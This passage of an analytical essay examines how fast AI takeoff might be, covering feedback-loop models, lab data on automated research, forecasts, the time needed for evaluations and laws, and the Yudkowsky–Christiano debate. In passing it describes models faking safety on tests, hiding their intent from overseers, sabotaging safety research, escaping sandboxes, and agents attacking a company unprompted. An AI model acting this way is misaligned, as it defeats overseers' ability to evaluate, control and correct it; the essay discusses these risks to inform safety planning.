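(The median for capability is lower than the best guess because the ranges for *k* and *σ* extend further below his best guesses than above them.)

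Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise one. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

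An explosion in this sense need not be quick. Each doubling of cumulative research eventually makes progress only about 5 percent faster at returns of 1.07, and about 3 percent slower at returns of 0.95. The number of months a given amount of progress takes would therefore depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up.

The model leaves out important factors that could bias its estimate in either direction. The only computation it includes is what AI researchers use to think, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training can't slow progress. This makes an explosion look more likely than it should. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing what to investigate, the model treats this only as extra efficiency on that task. Both assumptions could make an explosion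 look less likely.

Tadepalli's measure of capability is also open to question. He assumes that AI can do every task that would take a human expert up to a certain amount of time, and none that would take longer. But deciding which of two experiments to run may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly by asking how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive to meet that threshold.

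The threshold comes from multiplying three numbers, whose product has to exceed 1:

returns to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of software progress.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. The last number is 6.5, the points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which doubles the amount of research if each point increases it by about 15 percent.

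To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In between, engineers at Anthropic estimated in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so doubling software would increase research by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so the true gain per point may be well below 9 percent.

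However, 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made engineers only 10 percent more productive, and the other 8 brought the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent gain would then be about 16 percent per point, just above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because they cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting training and everything after it. If that is right and inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and even the average gain would exceed it.

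Their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak is therefore tentative. Like Tadepalli's, it depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The two analyses draw on some of the same studies, so their agreement on this is weaker evidence than it looks.

The feedback could also be strong in some areas and weak in others. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is initially more likely in work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then quickly get better at improving algorithms while progress in messier work stayed slow.

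### What the laboratories report

The best data on how much AI speeds up AI research come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far Claude had taken over each. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it published only aggregate shares, not the list of tasks or the rating for each.

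Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with the 26 percent. Even if Claude did that share of the work entirely by itself and in unlimited amounts, research in Tadepalli's model would reach at most about 2.2 times its previous amount, or 1.35 times with fixed proportions. But the share grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so this limit could soon be much higher.

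Other figures look more dramatic. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But a team that merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make discoveries eight times as fast. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and these were also their own estimates. Anthropic has also tested judgment by comparing Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time.

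OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its staff find the models useful, but it doesn't measure research results. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. Both can be true, since a laboratory can use its models a hundred times as much for routine coding without getting better results on difficult research. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but that people still set its research priorities, so its AI doesn't yet run the whole research process.

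None of these measurements rules out the one-year takeoff that Kokotajlo and Lifland described. They do suggest it hadn't started by September 2026, because that takeoff begins with AI that already makes software research five times as fast.

### How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

Many forecasts in this debate are about when takeoff will start. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, which also bears mainly on the start date. The group's estimate of a 1.5-year takeoff, by contrast, is about duration.

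Some forecasting questions depend on both when takeoff starts and how fast it is. In a small 2025 METR study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave 8 percent. Someone who expected a very fast takeoff in 2035 would also have given a low number, so the answers are weak evidence of how long takeoff would last.

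In its 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, AI Impacts separated the question of how long takeoff would take from the question of when it would happen. It asked them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then say what would follow.

| Median probability | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
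| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore expected takeoff to last longer than months but to finish eventually. But the starting point requires AI to do physical work too, and by then much of what others call takeoff would already be over. The survey also predates all the measurements of automated research described above.

MacAskill argues that a century of technological progress would probably fit into a decade even without the software feedback loop. In his conservative case, training runs stop growing, but algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computation available for running AI doubles every year. AI's research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

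He then works out how much effort a century of progress requires, using the growth equation with *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first rise 21.5-fold, because much of the added work is duplicated. It must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, to keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Over ten years this comes to

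21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620 times the initial effort.

MacAskill raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative case still exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. He adds that the slowest fields don't set the overall pace, since mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could together supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a reasonable way to calculate an average, but patients waiting for new drugs might see little benefit from that progress.

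The argument is weakest on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In a footnote, MacAskill considers a larger penalty for working in parallel, under which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and he concedes the case is no longer clear. The conclusion can therefore hold even if AI research effort falls far short of the estimate, but perhaps not if parallel work is severely limited.

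MacAskill's decade begins soon after AI matches human research effort, possibly a few years later. He expects AI to reach that point within two decades, but his argument doesn't depend on that date.

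## Which safety conclusions need smoothness and which need time

People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect it to be safer than a fast one. Some of their reasons depend on AI improving without jumps, some on takeoff lasting a long time, and some on both.

| Expected benefit of a slow takeoff | Requires smoothness | Requires calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can predict what the next model will be able to do | yes | no |
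| Researchers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones | yes | enough to study each one |
| Failures do little harm at first | yes | no |
| Each AI system can help make the next one safe | yes | little, if AI does most of the work |
| Researchers can run long experiments | no | yes |
| Legislatures can pass laws, and governments can set up agencies | no | yes |
| The public can decide how it wants to use AI | no | yes |
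| No developer gets far ahead of the others | yes | yes |
| People can act on warnings | yes | yes |

Learning from weaker systems also requires that they resemble the stronger ones. Two successive models on a smooth curve have similar scores but may still behave differently. For example, a model's ability to recognize a safety test could improve in small steps until the model can pass by pretending to be safe. Everything researchers had learned until then would be about models that couldn't pretend. Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the most convincing argument for future jumps. They mention that a model could do qualitatively different things once its reasoning is coherent enough, though they think such a jump is unlikely.

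A constant lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up, so one developer can get far ahead even if progress is smooth. The usual argument that this won't happen is that smooth progress rules out leaps. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path on Gan's smooth 18-month curve, six months behind and copying nothing. Six months in, the leader has covered about 10 percent of the distance and the rival is just starting. When the leader finishes, the rival has covered about 29 percent. The gap has grown from about 10 percent of the distance to about 71 percent, without a jump by either developer.

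### What DeepMind infers from each

For most technologies, developers can release a product in stages and fix what goes wrong. Shah and colleagues reject this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because waiting for the first one is too dangerous. But preparing for every imaginable danger would waste effort on problems that never arise. Their assumption of approximate continuity, that general capabilities won't jump relative to inputs, lets them prepare for the capabilities that look plausible over the next few increases in scale and leave the rest until there is better evidence. They can also test their safety methods on each new model and find out which of their beliefs stop holding as capability rises.

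For example, a company that sees its models getting better at hacking can improve its detection of misuse before the models become dangerous, and strengthen the closed environments it runs them in before one can copy itself out. If progress were less predictable, the company would need wider safety margins, and in the extreme case it couldn't afford adequate protection.

These conclusions hold for the order of events, but smoothness doesn't guarantee enough time to act on them. A defense that takes six months to build must be started at least six months before the dangerous model arrives. Shah and colleagues recognize that, because AI may accelerate AI research, people may have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. They propose using AI to accelerate safety research too, until AI does the vast majority of the intellectual work. They consider it safe to leave some risks for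 later only "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel".

The answer works if AI speeds up safety research about as much as capability research. If both go twelve times as fast, each new model gets as much safety work as before, but if safety research goes only four times as fast while capability research goes twelve, each model gets a third as much. Shah and colleagues expect roughly equal gains for now because the two kinds of research share many tasks, such as programming experiments and building data sets. They find the longer term hard to predict and say developers may have to invest more in AI for safety research if AI helps capability research more than safety research.

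There is some reason to expect that it will. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will first accelerate work that computers can easily check, and a benchmark score is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe. The AI doing the safety research must also be trustworthy. Shah and colleagues have two lines of defense. The first is to train a model to be aligned, which means it pursues the goals its developers intend, and the second is to limit the damage if it isn't. An aligned model will try its best to align its successor. Monitoring and access controls may stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but they can't make it do good research, and it might sabotage research that is hard for people to check.

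Even equal gains in research wouldn't be enough where people or institutions set the pace. Let *h* be the share of a safety project's duration that AI can't shorten, and let *s* be how many times as fast the rest becomes. If the steps follow one another,

new duration = old duration × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* is, the project takes at least *h* times as long as before. If models arrive twelve times as often, it can keep up only if people and institutions account for less than a twelfth of its original duration. Shah and colleagues do rely on some slow steps. They count on users collectively to discover capabilities that a company has missed, and AI can't give those users six months' experience with a model in two weeks. They also leave out governance, which is probably the part that AI can speed up least, although they call it at least as important as the technical work.

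### Five generations in five years or five months

Suppose developers release five generations of models, each better than the last by the same amount. In one case they release a new generation every year, and in the other every month. A full evaluation takes three months from the day of release. The evaluation of the first generation reveals a problem, and a law to deal with it takes effect two years after the evaluators report, 27 months after the first release.

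| | One generation a year | One generation a month |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations one team can finish between generations | 4 | 0 |
| Newest generation when the first evaluation ends | first | fourth |
| Earlier generations one team has evaluated when the fifth arrives | 4 | 1 |
| Newest generation when the law takes effect | third | fifth, released 23 months earlier |
| Generations that arrive after the law takes effect | 2 | 0 |

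With more teams, evaluators could cover every generation in the monthly case, but the model in each report would still be three generations old.

AI could help much more with the evaluation than with the law. If it made the whole three-month evaluation twelve times as fast, each one would take about a week, and four would again fit between generations. But if people spend one of those months trying out the model and deciding what the results mean, and AI speeds up only the other two months' work, the total falls to about five weeks and the next generation still arrives first. Most of the two years it takes to make a law is human work of this kind, which AI would not speed up.

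The legislature could also start two years before the first monthly generation arrives, so that a law is in force by then. It couldn't yet know what problem the models would pose, but it could require developers to finish evaluating each generation before releasing the next. The fifth generation would then come out at least twelve months after the first, instead of four.

If AI generations arrive monthly instead of yearly, but the steps between them stay the same size, the third generation is just as informative about the fourth, and a trend in score per generation is just as easy to extend. But nobody can finish studying the third generation before the fourth comes out. Now suppose five generations take five years, but the first four are nearly identical and the fifth makes almost the whole gain. Evaluators have time to write four careful reports, and the legislature has time to pass a law,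 but they will have learned very little about the fifth generation, which matters most.

Gan's model shows how much depends on whether AI speeds up safety research. He assumes that spending a fixed share of computation on safety produces knowledge at a constant monthly rate, however capable the models are. With his illustrative numbers, four years of safety research would reduce the danger from the fifth generation to about 2 percent of what it would otherwise be, while four months would reduce it only to about 71 percent. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI to speed up safety research as much as capability research accelerates. If AI made safety research twelve times as fast, four months of it would reduce the danger as much as four years would at the original rate.

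More time also adds risk in Gan's model. Some of the danger comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and this happens the same number of times in both cases. The rest comes from having a dangerous model in use, and it accumulates every month. Spreading the five generations over five years gives people more time to learn, but it also leaves more months in which something can go wrong.

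### How long a warning is useful

A warning helps only if it leaves people enough time to notice it, agree on what it means and act. Smoothness makes a warning more likely, but it doesn't determine how long people have to respond. If a minor failure in the second generation foreshadows a disaster in the fourth, people have two years to respond when generations arrive yearly and two months when they arrive monthly.

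An incident in July 2026 was arguably such a warning. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If he is right, evaluators had time for two to four consecutive three-month evaluations, but a law that takes two years would come too late. He seems to agree about the law, since The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime because legislation takes time and AI is advancing very quickly.

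The time to respond can also shrink while the distance in capability stays the same. In Gan's example, two rival countries agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Even if inspectors detected the later breach immediately, their government would have less than half as long to respond, although neither country's AI had improved during the pause.

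### Whether short timelines would make takeoff slower

If time during takeoff is valuable, it might be worth reaching AGI earlier to get a longer takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz set out this argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They were trying to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, and neither fully accepted it. Altman had written that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination.

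Hadshar and Lintz argue that an early takeoff is more likely to be slow and smooth, though they would prefer a later AGI if takeoff were equally slow and smooth either way. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were developing the most advanced AI. Most took the risks seriously, and they needed so much computing power that it was obvious who they were. This made it relatively easy for them to coordinate on going slowly. There was also little "compute overhang", meaning available computing power that developers aren't yet using for AI. If developers discovered how to build AGI after a large overhang had built up, they could scale it up very quickly.

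Hadshar and Lintz also argue that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it. During takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments could respond to something they had seen, and people could learn to live with AI by using it. Giving up some months before takeoff to gain fewer months during it could therefore be a good trade.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a pause before takeoff would shorten takeoff itself. Suppose developers pause for six months just before takeoff while computing power continues to double every six months. They then start with more chips, so takeoff lasts about 14.4 months instead of 18. The pause adds six months before takeoff and removes 3.6 months during it. The extra chips shorten takeoff without causing a jump, so in this model overhang affects duration and not smoothness. A commenter on the essay guessed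 that a six-month pause would remove three months later. By either estimate, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than about two earlier ones. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as earlier time, in which case the pause would lose more than it gained.

However, no single ratio can be right for every kind of work. A researcher may well learn ten times as much from a month with a far more powerful model. But a law that takes two years to pass can't be passed in 14 months or 18, so the months before takeoff may be the only ones a legislature can use.

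One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies that choose to hurry may get both short timelines and a fast takeoff. The commenter thought hurrying could still be a good bet. If takeoff is bound to be fast and alignment is hard, hurrying might reduce the chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. If overhang matters and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying might raise it from 5 percent to 50. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25 percent with hurrying and 3 percent without it. But these numbers are guesses, and the advantage comes entirely from assuming that hurrying helps so much in the second case.

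Another commenter thought chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software developers, because chip production depends on a fragile international supply chain. Slowing the growth in chips would reduce the overhang without bringing AGI forward, so it seems a better way to get what Hadshar and Lintz want.

Their premise about Western companies also looks much weaker now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that safety requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Coordination among Western companies looks more promising. In September 2026 Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that developers need to pace the frontier, though doing so is much harder than agreeing to it.

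### OpenAI's continuous path and Amodei's extra year or two

OpenAI also argues from smoothness in its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to think of AGI as a single discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI as concluding that if a single moment will decide everything, developers can only practice for it, and they end up treating weak systems with disproportionate caution, as OpenAI did when it held back its early model GPT-2. In a continuous world, OpenAI argues, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, which is why it releases its systems one after another.

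This follows from smoothness if successive systems resemble each other. But OpenAI also says that releasing systems in this way gives society time to adapt, which smoothness can't guarantee. If a new generation came out every month, society would have one month to adapt to each. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI criticizes OpenAI for being confusing about how quickly it expects AGI to develop, and asks what "continuous" means. The criticism is fair because a reader could take "continuous" as a promise that society will have time to adapt.

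OpenAI has since expressed more concern about time. In a post OpenAI published in September 2026, the writer expects AI systems to make capability jumps in the next few years at least as large as the recent ones, and increasingly to drive their own development. "Jumps" may mean only the differences between generations, so the post doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 statement. But the writer also fears that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down to study its systems more carefully as they approach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

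In September 2026, Amodei explicitly asked for time. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. He also wanted the public to have more time to deliberate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

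Amodei doesn't think extra time is always useful. In his view, the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year is valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what might go wrong with stronger ones. Hadshar and Lintz rely on a similar premise, that time is worth more once powerful systems exist. They used it to explain why one might hurry towards takeoff, while Amodei, who believes that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, uses it to argue for slowing down.

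A year is long enough for four consecutive three-month evaluations. Two years is long enough for the law in the example, but only if the legislature starts on the first day. The measures Amodei has proposed so far would probably gain much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause and recommends legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. They could presumably keep using older models in the meantime.

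| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are very uncertain median estimates that Lifland reports from his group's model. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Delaying a major training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days. Amodei would allow a government agency to lengthen the wait substantially, and the agency would have to do so to gain anything like a year.

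Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks even a year or two would be too short. He doubts researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence that soon, even if AI accelerates their work, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Better evidence about jumps wouldn't settle his disagreement with Amodei, because they differ mainly on how long the safety work will take and whether a pause is feasible.

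## Telling a verbal dispute from a real one, and restating the claim

Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be slow can each restate their view without the word "slow", by saying how many months a particular quantity will take to go from one milestone to another. If each then accepts the other's statement, they were only disagreeing about the word. More often some disagreement remains, and it may be about regulation or investment rather than AI.

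### Whether a slow takeoff means faster progress

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed *Takeoff Speeds*, the post in which Christiano proposed his four-year test. Yudkowsky commented on it passage by passage, and then the two talked for about two hours.

Christiano's post makes the odd-sounding claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress. He thinks people disagree mainly about what will happen before superintelligence, not about what it will do once it exists. If takeoff is slow, weaker AI systems will already be changing the world in the years before superintelligence, so AI will matter more, and sooner. Yudkowsky thought this framing was disingenuous. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future.

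Both compared a gradual curve with an abrupt one, but they lined the curves up at different points. The percentages in this invented example are the share of the world's work that AI does.

| Year | Gradual takeoff | Abrupt takeoff ending in 2040 | Abrupt takeoff ending in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 2032 | 5% | 1% | superintelligence |
| 2036 | 25% | 1% | superintelligence |
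| 2039 | 70% | 1% | superintelligence |
| 2040 | superintelligence | superintelligence | superintelligence |

Christiano compares the gradual takeoff with the abrupt one that also ends in 2040. AI does more of the world's work in every year before then if takeoff is gradual, and by 2039 it does 70 times as much as in the abrupt case. Yudkowsky compares the gradual takeoff with an abrupt one that ends sooner. AI is slightly further along in the gradual case until 2032, but in that case it takes another eight years to become superintelligent.

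Yudkowsky objects that the date of superintelligence depends on how intelligence scales, which is part of what he and Christiano disagree about. Someone who thinks one good idea and enough computation could be sufficient has reason to expect superintelligence earlier than someone who thinks it will take thousands of small improvements. Giving both curves the same end date removes that difference from the graph.

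He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that the abrupt curve must end first. Raemon, who complained about the term "slow takeoff", gives a reason to expect the opposite. In a smooth takeoff, weaker AI systems help to build stronger ones throughout, whereas in an abrupt one hardly anyone uses AI for AI research until near the end. If that help saved ten years, the smooth takeoff ending in 2040 would have to be compared with an abrupt one ending in 2050.

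"Slow takeoff means faster progress" is true if superintelligence would arrive no earlier in an abrupt takeoff than in a slow one. If it would arrive earlier in an abrupt takeoff, a slow takeoff means slightly more progress at first and much less afterwards. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept this, and on this point they disagree only about the word "faster". They would still disagree about what happens before superintelligence.

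### Whether weaker systems change the world first

Christiano's main claim in the conversation is that earlier systems could do practically the same things as a world-ending prototype. If some system can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, and that one would have reached superintelligence first.

Yudkowsky agrees that there will be earlier systems, since in hindsight one can always find something that came before. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it was critical. But he denies that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. He and Christiano can therefore both accept that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano means years before, while Yudkowsky thinks it could be a month or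 an hour and that it makes little difference which. So a claim that uses "before", like one that uses "slow", needs a number.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the impact could arrive all at once. One is that a small technical change can bring a large gain in ability. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that people have, but nowhere near a tenth of their effect on the world. Christiano had already replied in his post that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers will try to make every system as useful as possible, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky answers that the example still proves that some small change to a brain can make it far more general, and that developers might find a similar change whatever they are aiming for. That seems right, but it only establishes that such a change is possible, not that developers will find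 it before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

Another reason is that the world contains thresholds. Suppose an AI can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from the people who run it. It would still expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. An AI that could hide everything might act at once. A small increase in capability would then have changed behavior completely, and a graph of only the harm done by AI would show a jump.

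Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the average is 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none over 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they become about 22 million. A tiny difference determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away, and Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI starts to improve itself.

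In a nuclear chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons grows smoothly, by only 0.1 percent per generation. The reaction is quick because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. We can't infer from this how long a generation of AI improvement lasts.

Christiano thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and he sees no reason why that should happen only once AI can double its abilities in ten seconds. He expects AI at that point to take something like a year to become twice as impactful, not weeks. He also describes how the pace might pick up, with AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to only twelve months. The last part of Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore also be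 over too soon for a government that needs two years to pass a law. He and Yudkowsky disagree much more about the years before that last part.

Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on how to measure the speed of AI progress. When Christiano asked whether it could be measured, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested the amount of computation needed for a given task, or the quality of the output that a fixed budget buys. For Go, he would use the gain in playing strength per year or per unit of research spending. Yudkowsky thought the computation figures would be interesting, but not obviously relevant to anything important. This is a real dispute rather than a verbal one, because Yudkowsky understood the proposals and doubted that they would reveal much about the danger.

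World output is no better as a measure, because Yudkowsky expects laws and bureaucracy to keep it on trend until the end, even if AI becomes very useful. He says that designing a vaccine takes a day and getting permission to sell it takes years. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and much else, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse. Near the end, Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky didn't expect a model that earned a lot of money to come out of nowhere, even if one that could end the world might. Part of their disagreement about Christiano's four-year test is therefore about how much regulators will hold AI back.

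Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about investors. Christiano expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time AI becomes dangerous, which would make it hard for anyone to pull ahead. He thinks AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a special case because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had previously set the records. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often come from places where few people were looking. The Wright brothers spent a tiny amount compared with all spending on ways to travel, and no competitor had an airplane that was only slightly worse. Similarly, someone might spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach to AGI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it.

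Christiano named two things that would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. One is a sudden rise in spending, such as the world spending $1 trillion on AI research in a single year after spending $100 billion in its entire history. The other is a long period in which people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day become willing. Conditions like these are more useful than another argument about whether takeoff is "slow", because someone could check them in advance.

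### Why they couldn't find a bet

People often propose a bet to find out whether a disagreement is real. Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to agree on one about Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected its income to climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology either stagnated for five years or leaped ahead in two and was adopted by programmers everywhere.

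They considered betting on whether income from the programming tool would grow smoothly or in jumps. But programmers might adopt the tool slowly even if its abilities jumped, which would make the bet unfair to Yudkowsky. He added that competition could keep earnings far below the value of the product. They had chosen income because it is easy to count, but it was a poor measure of what either of them cared about.

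A bet on economic growth looked more promising. World output was growing by 3 or 4 percent a year, and Christiano thought it very likely that it would grow by 10 percent in some year before the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve. His view didn't rule it out, but he readily said that such growth would fit Christiano's view much better. However, Yudkowsky could never collect on the bet, because he would win only if the world ended without such a year.

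The failure to find a bet doesn't make the dispute verbal. Christiano made definite predictions about the years before superintelligence, but Yudkowsky's view allowed so many outcomes in those years that few would count against it. Christiano fairly concluded that if Yudkowsky's view makes no distinctive predictions about those years, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that events so far have confirmed it. Yudkowsky had done so several times that evening, citing AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2.

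### Shorter disputes

The same question came up a few years later on LessWrong, when a commenter wrote that slow takeoff had largely won the debate. Another replied that people had expected sudden, rapid progress only once AI could do AI research and improve itself. He found it mildly surprising that progress had been smooth until then, but thought this had never been the main point of dispute. He also offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's economic prediction would fail.

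The two commenters could both be right, because they were talking about different periods. The early record is still relevant to the later period, though. If AlphaGo counts as evidence for later jumps, years without a clear jump must count as evidence against them. But that evidence is weak, and it doesn't show how many months the later period will take.

Kokotajlo expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition because he thinks superintelligence is only a few years away, which is too soon for weaker systems to double the economy first. This reason has almost nothing to do with jumps in AI capability. Suppose superintelligence arrives in three years and world output doubles in the year after that. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must also have doubled over the four years before that year. One of those four years has already passed with about 3 percent growth, so output would have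 to grow by about 25 percent a year for the next three. Someone who considers that impossible will predict a "fast" takeoff even if they expect every new AI model to be only slightly better than the last.

Christiano had recognized this limit in 2021. He told Yudkowsky that if superintelligence arrived as early as 2025, some important assumptions behind his prediction would have been wrong, and he wouldn't rely much on that prediction. His test therefore depends partly on the timeline, although people use it to describe takeoff.

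The model in which AI output triples every year also comes from a partly verbal dispute. A writer on LessWrong had argued that AI might improve steadily but hardly affect world output until just before it became transformative, so that takeoff would be slow in technology but fast in the economy. Christiano replied with the tripling model, in which a four-year doubling does come first. The writer found this plausible and agreed that it basically fit the definition of slow.

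A real disagreement then emerged, over a question economists could investigate without using the word "takeoff". Christiano thought people and AI would produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would spread AI's economic effects over a longer period. Another participant thought this effect was small enough to ignore, and said he would consider a slow takeoff likely if he changed his mind about it.

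In the same discussion, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. This was a smaller concession to Yudkowsky than it sounds, because nearly all of the increase was for cases close to the boundary of Christiano's own definition. He gave less than 10 percent to the kind of takeoff in which AI seems to leap from one level to another. An accurate headline saying that he now considered a fast takeoff about as likely as not would have misled most people.

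Some disputes disappear completely once the terms are clear, without anyone changing their mind about AI. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* complained that "continuous" was a perfectly good word and that adding "slow" only confused people. One of the writers replied that a takeoff can be continuous and very short. The commenter then realized that he had taken "long timelines" to mean a long takeoff, and "slow" to mean "continuous". He suggested spelling out that the essay's graphs showed three separate things.

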